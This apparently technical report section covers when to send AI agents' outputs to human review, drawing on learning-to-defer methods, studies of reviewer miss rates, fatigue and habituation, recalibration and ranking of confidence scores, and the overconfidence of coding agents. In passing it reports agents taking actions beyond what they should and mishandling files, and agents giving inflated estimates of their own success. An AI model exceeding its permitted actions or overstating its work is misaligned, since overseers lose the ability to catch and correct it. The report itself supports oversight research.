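### Learning to defer

Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, uses such data to train a classifier and its escalation rule together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines the system loss as the average of the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps and the expert's loss on the cases it defers. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and asking the expert adds no loss, the best rule is to defer whenever q is at least p, the probability of the most likely label. This is the rule above with c = 0. Chow's rule is the special case where deferring always has the same loss.

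An obvious way to apply the rule is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail if the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier limited to a straight boundary does badly on both groups when it is trained to fit both. Fitting only the smaller group would work better, since the expert can handle the larger one, but the classifier can only learn to do this if its training takes the expert into account.

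Minimising the system loss directly is computationally hard, so they use a substitute that is easier to minimise. They add one extra output to the classifier, meaning "defer", and use the softmax function to turn all the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss for each training case is

−log(share of the correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

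The first term rewards the classifier for predicting the correct label, and the second rewards it for deferring when the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that a model flexible enough to minimise it fully makes the same decisions as the best rule. At the minimum, the share of each label is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share of "defer" is q/(1 + q). The denominators match, so comparing the shares is the same as comparing p with q. For example, if p is 0.80 and q is 0.95, the shares are 0.41 and 0.49, so the system defers.

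Consistency doesn't guarantee good results from simple models. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a test case where a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors. None of the earlier methods they tried, including this one, found a good pair. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair in general. They provide an exact method that works for datasets of moderate size and can also limit the share of cases that go to people.

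### Estimating the accuracy of several reviewers

The softmax form can give impossible probabilities when an operator wants to know how likely a reviewer is to be right, and not just whether to defer. The operator has to calculate that probability, q, as t/(1 − t), where t is the share of "defer". A share of 0.49 gives a q of about 0.96, but a share of 0.55 gives about 1.22, and a probability can't exceed 1.

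Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extend the analysis to systems that choose among several experts. Each expert has a separate "defer" output, and the estimate for expert j is

qⱼ = tⱼ / (1 − sum of all the experts' shares)

Because of the sum, an error in one expert's share affects the estimates for all the others. Suppose two experts are right 90% and 50% of the time. Their correct shares are 0.375 and 0.208. If the model sets the better expert's share 0.05 too high, the estimate for the weaker expert rises from 50% to 57%, even though that expert's share hasn't changed.

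The alternative, one-versus-all, trains each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Each expert's estimate is 1/(1 + exp(−gⱼ)), where gⱼ is the raw output for that expert. The estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the outputs for other experts.

Verma and colleagues tested both forms with simulated experts. On small photographs, with between 4 and 20 experts, the ECE of the estimated expert accuracy was about 2% for one-versus-all and 4.5% for softmax. In another test, one expert guessed at random while three others improved. The softmax estimate of the guesser's accuracy got worse almost in step with the others' improvement, while the one-versus-all estimate stayed accurate. One-versus-all had the higher system accuracy with 12 or fewer experts, but softmax had the highest with 20, despite its worse calibration. A deferral decision depends only on which option has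 the largest output, so errors in the estimates affect it only if they change which option that is.

### How often people miss an agent's errors

Learning to defer usually assumes that the expert answers the question from scratch. Someone reviewing an agent instead sees a finished output and decides whether to approve it, so the natural measure is the share of errors they miss, m. If reviewers never spoil correct outputs, a review prevents (1 − p) × (1 − m) errors on average, and the threshold becomes

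p < 1 − c / (e × (1 − m))

With the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.95 for a perfect reviewer to about 0.917 for one who misses 40% of errors. An output with a 0.90 probability of being correct is still worth reviewing.

A miss rate of 40% is realistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), when participants were prompted to decide during the task, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

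The miss rate also depends on the kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed a visible check, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Using a single miss rate for all outputs would therefore overstate the value of reviewing code that looks fine and passes its checks.

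Operators need to measure q or m on outputs with known answers, just as they do for the agent's confidence scores, rather than rely on how sure reviewers say they are. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used a new interface that set out each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

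### Review capacity

A reviewer's error rate may also depend on how much the policy asks them to review. Suppose reviewers leave 2% of outputs wrong when they check 150 from the batch of 1,000, but 6% when they check 400. At 2%, the threshold is 0.93, so an operator following the rule would add the 250 outputs with a 0.90 probability of being correct. Reviewing all 400 raises the error rate to 6%, which lowers the threshold to 0.89, so the operator would then remove those 250 outputs again. The operator has to compare the total costs of whole policies instead. Reviewing 150 outputs costs 830 and reviewing 400 costs 1,000. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, reviewing 400 would have cost only 680.

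*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this effect on its 125 labelled agent actions, 83 of which its author considered dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through.

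| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the escalation rate rises, fewer dangerous actions bypass review, but more get past a tired reviewer. Above the best rate, the second effect is larger. According to the paper, this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to data from real people. The labels are also one author's judgement. When language models played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately with each other, and their majority vote matched the author's labels 74% of the time.

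The result also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, any extra escalations would come at the end, after the reviewer had already seen the riskier ones. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so escalating more would then never let more of them through. An ordinal policy can therefore prevent much of the harm from fatigue by sorting the queue, provided the scores rank risk well and the actions can wait, which they can't when an agent pauses for approval at every step.

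### Evidence on fatigue and habit

Evidence from real reviewers is less clear than the simulation. The largest study is Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which covers 360 experts reading mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they detected didn't fall over up to 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also got faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because of fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study discussed in the paper found that detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. Both patterns could come from experts becoming less willing to recall women as a session goes on, rather than from a loss of skill.

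The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, so these results may not apply to people who have to keep up with an agent. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling a radiologist's reading speed increases missed findings by 25%. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, emergency reports needed slightly fewer corrections at night than by day, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper suggests lower workloads may have helped, since radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day.

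When people review AI agents' work, there is more evidence that their scrutiny declines than that their accuracy does. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell. But the agents received updates during this period, and the study didn't measure code quality, so reviewers may have approved more because the code was better.

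Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a setting that approves every action, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. For these users, m is 100%, and escalating more outputs has no value.

### Policies that adapt to the reviewer

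If a reviewer's accuracy changes predictably, the escalation policy can account for this. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that considers both the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled. The policy learns by trial and error on simulated experts who warm up and then tire, and it must keep the share of cases sent to them within set limits. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best method that ignored fatigue. It also did better than the other methods when tested with a fatigue curve from a mammography study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but the experts in this test were still simulated.

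Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead let the policy learn from whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They based their simulated experts on three real people who had labelled photographs and whose accuracy changed over the session. With these simulated experts, the policy raised system accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a fixed deferral rule. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's actual answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

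Most of the benefit came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers made results at most 0.36 points worse, though feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. The policy receives feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

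### Reviewing patient records on a fixed budget

A study of cancer records shows how an operator can use both readings when review time is scarce. Researchers often need to know a patient's line of therapy, meaning which successive stage of treatment the patient is on. A change of drugs may start a new line or continue the current one, and the records often don't give the doctor's reason. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026), Oni, Sengupta and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini make these decisions for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already classified the same patients for an earlier study, so the team could simulate different ways of choosing which patients to review.

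Their method bases its confidence on how clinicians have judged similar treatment changes. Suppose clinicians have reviewed 18 changes of a certain type and judged 17 of them to be new lines. The method first estimates the chance of a new line as (17 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 0.9, so its starting estimate of the error probability is 0.1 if the model says "new line" and 0.9 if it says "same line". It then updates this with the model's record, giving the starting estimate the weight of four reviewed cases. If the model said "new line" all 18 times and clinicians overturned it once, the estimated error probability is

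(1 + 4 × 0.1) / (18 + 4) = 0.064

The confidence for a patient is the product of the confidences for all their treatment changes. With five changes at 0.936 each, it is 0.936⁵, or about 0.72. In each round, clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence, and their decisions update the estimates and go into the model's instructions as precedents.

Only the order of the scores affects which patients are chosen for review. In simulations with groups of 100 patients, clinicians had to review 44.6% of them before the share of all patients with an uncorrected error fell to 5% and stayed there. They had to review 62.2% when using the model's stated confidence and 81.9% with random selection. With perfect selection, they would have had to review 29.8%. Stated confidence was a poor guide partly because 96% of those scores were at least 8 out of 10.

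The method uses the confidence values to decide when clinicians can stop reviewing. In real use, nobody would know the error rate among unreviewed patients, so the method estimates the remaining errors by adding up one minus the confidence for each unreviewed patient and dividing by the total number of patients. This estimate typically fell to 5% once clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, although the true figure had reached 5% at 42%. The cautious estimate therefore led to extra reviews, but the true error rate at the stopping point was 2.1%, and it stayed at or below 5% in all 100 simulated groups. With the model's stated confidence, the estimate didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients.

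The estimates were safe in these simulations, but the method doesn't guarantee that they always will be, because it learns from the patients it selects for review rather than from a random audit sample. The study also treats the clinicians' decisions as correct. If they were wrong about 5% of the patients they reviewed, reviewing 56% would add 2.8 percentage points to the error rate, raising it from 2.1% to 4.9%. The estimate wouldn't include these errors, because it covers only unreviewed patients.

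## Does recalibrating a score send better outputs to review?

In the cancer-record study, clinicians had far fewer patients to review with a better score than with the language model's stated confidence. Recalibrating a poor score usually won't bring a similar gain. Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to observed accuracy on graded outputs, and most of these maps keep the outputs in the same order, so reviewers don't find the errors any sooner. It would help an operator estimate how many errors remain.

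### Why the review queue usually stays the same

Suppose the map φ is strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always gets a higher recalibrated score.

1. If output i has a lower raw score than output j, it also has a lower recalibrated score. If the two are tied, they stay tied.
2. Sorting by raw score or by recalibrated score therefore gives the same list, with the same ties.
3. A quota of m reviews takes the m lowest outputs on the list. With the same rule for breaking ties, these are the same m outputs before and after recalibration.

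Recalibration can change which outputs a fixed threshold sends to review, but some threshold on the raw scores would select the same outputs. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, recalibrating the inflated scores would lower the total cost from 770 to 520 at a threshold of 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.98 without recalibrating would have the same effect.

Suppose an agent gives a score of 0.9 to an output with a 70% chance of being correct and 0.8 to one with a 95% chance. Recalibrating the scores with any strictly increasing map still leaves the first output with the higher score. A threshold can therefore send both outputs to review, neither, or only the second, which is more likely to be correct, but it can't send only the first.

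### Temperature scaling and binning

The proof doesn't cover every recalibration method. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) discuss two common exceptions in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

The first is temperature scaling, the most widely used method for classifiers. A classifier gives each possible label a raw number, its logit. Softmax turns the logits into shares, and the largest share serves as the confidence score. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before this step. If dⱼ is the top label's lead over rival j, then

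confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T))

With two labels, the top label has only one rival, so a larger lead means higher confidence at every temperature, and changing the temperature can't reorder the inputs. This includes correctness models, which only choose between "right" and "wrong". With more labels, the order can change. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one input's top label leads both rivals by 1, while another's leads one rival by 0.1 and the other by 3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input ranks higher at T = 3. The higher temperature brings both of the first input's rivals much closer to its top label, but the second input's close rival was already almost level and could get only slightly closer.

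The paper argues that such swaps are rare because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, since a pair ends up swapped whenever the temperature at which it changes places lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. Better evidence comes from earlier experiments that the paper cites, in which temperature scaling improved ranking slightly.

The second exception is histogram binning, which gives all outputs in a score interval the same new score, the accuracy observed in that interval. Suppose 200 outputs score 0.92 and are right 85% of the time, and another 200 score 0.98 and are right 97% of the time. A team that reviews the lower-scoring 200 catches 30 errors. If both groups fall into one bin, all 400 outputs get a score of 0.91, and reviewing 200 at random catches 18 errors on average. Isotonic regression, which fits the best map that never decreases,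 can also create ties because its map often has flat sections.

Rabanser and Papernot recommend against binning and suggest adding tiny random numbers to break ties, but this doesn't restore the lost order. It is better to keep both scores, sorting by the raw one and using the recalibrated one wherever the policy needs a probability.

Binning can also reverse the order of two groups, because a bin with higher scores can have lower accuracy. With a separate bin for each score, this would correct the order for agent C from the first section, which was backwards. With real data and small bins, a reversal may just be noise.

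### How far a score is from perfect order

To measure what better ordering could achieve, Rabanser and Papernot compare a score with a perfect order, which accepts every correct output before any wrong one. If a is the agent's overall accuracy and c the coverage, the accuracy among accepted outputs under a perfect order is

- 1, if c is at most a
- a/c, if c is greater than a

The first line applies while there are correct outputs left to accept. After that, each additional output is an error, so the number of correct outputs accepted stays fixed. The selective-classification gap at coverage c is this ideal accuracy minus the accuracy the score achieves.

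For example, suppose a support agent answers 1,000 questions, half about billing and half about technical faults.

| Type of question | Score | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.9 | 250 | 98% |
| Billing | 0.8 | 250 | 92% |
| Technical | 0.9 | 250 | 82% |
| Technical | 0.8 | 250 | 68% |

Overall, the score is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct, as are 80% of those scored 0.8. At 50% coverage, the policy accepts the 500 answers scored 0.9 and gets 90% accuracy. A perfect ranking would accept 500 correct answers, because 850 are correct in total, so the policy's accuracy is 10 percentage points below the best possible.

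Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

- Noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because the input doesn't settle the answer.
- Approximation error is the extra error from using a classifier that is worse than the best possible one.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong outputs. It compares the accepted outputs with an equal number of those most likely to be correct.
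- Statistical error comes from measuring on a limited sample. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many graded outputs halve it.
- The remaining term covers imperfect training and changes in the inputs.

For the support agent, the best half to accept is all the billing answers, which are 95% correct. Ranking error is therefore 5 points. The other 5 points of the gap are errors that remain even with this ranking. They are noise if nobody could have answered correctly from the question as written, and approximation error if a better model could have.

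The paper calls this an "error budget", but the terms don't add up to the gap. Noise and approximation error together equal the error rate among accepted answers, which is 10% here. Adding the ranking error gives 15 points for a gap of 10. The printed formula for approximation error is also wrong. It compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is 1, so it assigns the maximum error to a classifier that correctly predicts 0 with certainty. The definition above follows the paper's description instead, and the limit holds under that definition.

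Recalibrating a score with a strictly increasing map doesn't change which outputs the policy accepts at a given coverage, so the ranking error and the whole gap stay the same.

### Recalibration and reordering on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using three image classifiers of different sizes. They compared four confidence scores: the raw softmax score, the same score after temperature scaling, a score from self-adaptive training, and a score from a deep ensemble. Self-adaptive training relabels doubtful training examples using the model's own predictions and adds an "abstain" label. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, in this case five, trained from different random starting points.

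The paper measures calibration by the ECE and ranking by the excess area, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the excess area almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both. The ensemble reduced the excess area the most, to 0.065 for the smallest network, with an ECE of 0.019. The paper reports the same pattern on two other image datasets.

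The ensemble has information that a single network's score lacks, because its five networks can disagree more about one image than about another with the same raw score. But an ensemble also changes the predictions, so some of its advantage could come from making fewer errors. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), removes this effect in a separate experiment by stopping training early so that every method has the same overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, that accuracy was 77%, or 230 errors per 1,000 images. The table converts the thesis's results into a quota of 200 reviews.

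| Order of review | Errors reviewed | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46 | 184 |
| Raw softmax | 95 | 135 |
| Self-adaptive training | 101 | 129 |
| Disagreement during training | 115 | 115 |
| Deep ensemble | 116 | 114 |
| Perfect | 200 | 30 |

With the ensemble, reviewers catch about a fifth more errors for the same amount of work. Disagreement during training does almost as well. This score compares the final model's prediction with those of earlier versions saved along the way, so it needs one training run instead of five. All the scores still rank outputs far from perfectly.

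Excess area is hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy, because even a random order's excess area depends on accuracy. A random order gives accuracy a at every coverage, while a perfect order averages a − a × ln(a), so a random order has an excess area of −a × ln(a). Rabanser and Papernot report that the excess area on science questions fell from 0.114 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to 0.091 for the version with 12 billion. Accuracy also rose from 56% to 69%, which lowers the excess area of a random order from 0.324 to 0.257. Both models therefore have about 35% of the excess area of a random order. On a broader set of exam questions, the shares are 35% and 37%. By this measure, the larger model's score is no better at picking out errors.

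With the smaller Gemma model, temperature scaling again lowered the ECE without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

### The cost of weak ranking

A well-calibrated score can still send many correct outputs to review. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a language model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence scores closely match its observed accuracy. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold its least confident answers, including 52% of the correct ones, to bring its error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of the correct answers, and the share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

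Suppose an operator sends the withheld answers to review instead. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are correct, so reviewers would see this many correct answers while intercepting at least 200 of the 250 wrong ones:

| AUROC | Correct answers sent to review |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 |
| 0.85 | about 210 |
| 0.95 | fewer than 38 |

Recalibration can't lower the first figure, because the scores are already calibrated.

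Yona and colleagues consider models that decline to answer, where a withheld correct answer is lost. Review only delays a correct answer, though it takes a reviewer's time. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, as in the earlier examples, intercepting 200 errors saves 4,000, far more than the cost of roughly 600 reviews. Weak ranking does more harm when the team has time for only 200 or 300 reviews. The percentages also depend on the simulated error rate and the spread of the scores, so an operator can't work them out from the AUROC alone.

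### Accepting only trustworthy probabilities

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) argue in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that people sometimes need the probability itself, so catching errors isn't always the right aim. One of their examples is a model that uses a chest scan to estimate a patient's risk of developing lung cancer within six years. If the risk is 30%, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor would treat this patient differently from one with a risk of 1%.

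Choosing by confidence worked badly on scans from a Boston hospital, because the most confident predictions were mostly for patients at low risk. When Fisch and colleagues rejected the least confident 10% of predictions, the rejected group contained a disproportionate share of the patients who went on to develop cancer, so many of the patients who most needed an estimate did not get one.

An alternative is selective calibration, which accepts a prediction when its probability is likely to be accurate, even if that probability is close to 50%. For example, among accepted patients with a predicted cancer risk of 30%, 30% should develop cancer. In the simplest illustration, a visible yes-or-no feature divides the inputs into two groups. The scores are exactly right in one group and too low by a constant amount in the other. Accepting only the first group removes all the calibration error without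 changing any scores.

The feature that separates good scores from bad ones isn't known in advance. Fisch and colleagues train a small network to find it, using the original model's confidence, its predicted label and several measures of how unusual the input is. The training penalises the network for accepting cases with similar scores when those scores are far from the outcomes. It also uses artificially altered data to teach the network which kinds of input produce misleading scores. In tests on images and lung scans, this reduced calibration error among accepted cases by 18–25% compared with the usual ways of selecting them. On the lung scans, it also rejected relatively fewer of the patients who later developed cancer.

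Selective calibration does change which outputs go to review, but it screens for untrustworthy scores, not errors. Outputs that score 0.5 and are wrong half the time would pass because their scores are accurate. A policy that takes scores literally could apply selective calibration first, send outputs with untrustworthy scores to review, and compare the other scores with the cost-based threshold.

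Selective recalibration fits the selection rule and the recalibration map together. For the support agent, no single map suits every answer scored 0.9, because the map should raise billing answers to 0.98 and lower technical answers to 0.82. If the selection rule sends all technical answers to review, one map is enough for the remaining billing answers.

### Calibration within groups

The operator could instead fit one map for billing answers and another for technical ones. Each map is increasing, so the order within each type stays the same. But the order between types changes. A billing answer with a raw score of 0.8 now gets 0.92, so it ranks above a technical answer with a raw score of 0.9, which gets 0.82.

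With a quota of 500 reviews, the original score sends all the answers scored 0.8 to review and accepts 50 errors. Separate maps send all the technical answers to review and accept 25 errors. AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.75, although ECE is 0 in both cases. Calibrating over all answers together couldn't produce this improvement, because the original score was already calibrated that way.

The improvement extends beyond this example. If the new score is the true probability of being correct given the raw score and the type of question, then by the swap argument for quotas, no other order based on the same information accepts fewer errors at any quota. This guarantee doesn't hold when the probabilities are estimated. If a group has an accuracy of 80% and the operator grades 25 outputs from it, the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. This is enough to put two similar groups in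 the wrong order, so splitting outputs into very fine groups can make the ranking worse.

Multicalibration takes the same idea further and requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, which can overlap. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links multicalibration to predicting a model's own errors. The result compares the model's implied chance of an error, which is one minus its confidence, with the prediction of a second model that also has access to the input. The second model's advantage is how much it lowers the average squared error. Roughly, a second model can have a substantial advantage only if the original scores are miscalibrated for some group that it can identify, and any such miscalibration gives some second model an advantage.

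For the support agent, a second model that knows the type of question has an advantage of 0.0104. Rabanser and Papernot go too far in saying that this advantage "precisely quantifies" the remaining ranking error, because inflated scores can also produce an advantage. The inflated scores in the batch of 1,000 are already in the correct order, yet they give a second model an advantage of 0.0106. An operator should therefore recalibrate the original score before making the comparison, so that the second model gets no credit for fixing scores that are merely too high.

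The paper also derives a limit on ranking error, √(2 × advantage), for every level of coverage. The proof leaves out a division by coverage, so the limit can fail when a policy accepts few outputs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs score 0.51 and are all wrong. The rest score 0.50, and the second model can identify 10 of them as certain to be right but can't improve on 0.50 for the others. Its advantage is 0.005, so the formula limits ranking error to about 10 percentage points. But a policy that accepts the top 1% accepts only wrong outputs, when it could have accepted only right ones. The corrected limit is √(2 × advantage / coverage).

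Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict an image classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the network's advantage grew substantially during training when the classifier used raw or temperature-scaled softmax scores, but hardly grew with self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On photographs of car models, only the ensemble kept the advantage from growing. These results fit the ranking results, but they show changes since the first round of training. A flat line therefore doesn't prove that the small network had no advantage.

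An operator can run a similar test on an agent. After recalibrating the score, the operator trains a second model on graded outputs to predict errors from the score, the type of task, the tools used and anything else known before review. The operator then compares how many errors would go to review under each ranking at the team's actual quota, using graded outputs not used to fit the recalibration or the second model. If the second model's ranking sends more errors to review, the team should use it to choose which outputs to review.

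## How good are the scores of today's language models and agents?

Most published tests of language models use stated confidence, which is usually too high by an amount that depends heavily on how hard the task is. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models' answers and confidence scores on three sets of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 91% of medical exam questions right, with an ECE of 3.5%. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, it got 21% right, with an ECE of 70.5%. These figures imply that its average confidence was about 90% on both sets. It was well calibrated on the medical questions because its accuracy there happened to match its usual confidence.

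The same effect may explain some of the recent progress in calibration. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and rated their confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Claude models. Ranking quality generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and it fell in some of the newest models.

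Accuracy also rose over this period, which can improve calibration by itself. An agent that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.4 when it is right half the time and 0.1 when it is right 80% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. The GAIA results fit this pattern, but they don't prove that higher accuracy caused the better calibration.

Faulty answer keys can make calibration look worse than it is. An earlier check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Dropping the faulty tasks improved measured calibration, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong. An operator who grades an audit sample carelessly will have the same problem.

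### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that it worked. The second agent made one estimate from the task and the existing code alone, and another after reading the finished patch. In a third version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

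| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

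All the estimates are far too high on average. If an operator accepted every patch given an estimate of at least 70% after the work, 72% of the failing patches would take effect without review. The bug search lowers this to 45%.

The rankings are also poor. For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked patches slightly better than the one made after it, despite using less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the second agent less critical. In one case, that agent's estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it read a patch that turned out to fail. But the differences in AUROC aren't statistically significant. For Claude's estimates before the work, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78, which is from no better than chance to fairly good.

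Recalibration could replace the bug search for GPT but perhaps not for the other two models. The bug search lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for working patches (0.11) as for failing ones (0.12). It reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while a simple recalibration of the original estimates reduced it to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failing patches than for working ones. This improved the ranking, which recalibration can't do if it keeps the estimates in the same order. These differences could be due to chance, however. The search also more than doubled the cost of each estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52.

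In the same study, Claude also estimated its chance of success during the runs. From the quarter mark to the halfway mark, its mean estimate fell from 58% to 37%, which was closer to the true success rate and reduced the ECE from 0.31 to 0.19. But AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, as Claude became more doubtful about nearly all its runs, including the ones that would succeed.

An operator with estimates from both before and after the work could combine them, and the better method depends on how the policy uses the score. For GPT, taking the lower estimate gave an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while the higher one gave 0.44 and 0.68. Claude's results followed the same pattern. If it holds in a larger sample, a policy that takes the score literally would do better with the lower estimate, and a review quota would do better with the higher one.

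### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

An agent's run may involve dozens of steps, such as searches, calculations and changes to records. Multiplying the agent's confidences for the individual steps can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss.

Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds half the time. The agent gives each step a confidence of 0.5, so both scores are calibrated, and multiplying them gives 0.25. If both steps succeed only when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if the second step needs tails instead, the task always fails. The step scores are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the correct probability of success for both.

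For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product is right only when ρ is 0. It is too low when failures tend to occur in the same runs, as they will if an early mistake causes later ones. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase the number of steps an expert planner would still need. With the Qwen3.5-9B model, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs got through those steps without a mistake.

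Overconfidence in individual steps can be a much bigger problem than correlation between their errors. If an agent assigns 0.95 confidence to each of four independent steps but is right only 80% of the time on each, the product of its scores is 0.81, while the true probability that all four steps are right is 0.41. When Lin and colleagues tested chains of four unrelated questions, the step scores had an ECE of 0.16–0.20 and their products had an ECE of 0.36–0.53. In the one set of chains with correlated errors, overconfidence in the steps had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

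These results reflect how the labels are defined as well as how agents behave. If a step counts as correct only when the task can still succeed after it, every successful run consists of correct steps by definition, and the second coin example no longer works. But nobody can check that label while the agent is working, because it depends on what could happen later.

### Do the scores rank runs, or only measure their length?

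Under a review quota, the product of an agent's step confidences has to rank runs sensibly, but it doesn't have to be a probability. The product tends to rank long runs below short ones. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five steps at 0.93 give 0.70, so the long run ranks lower even though the agent was more confident in each step.

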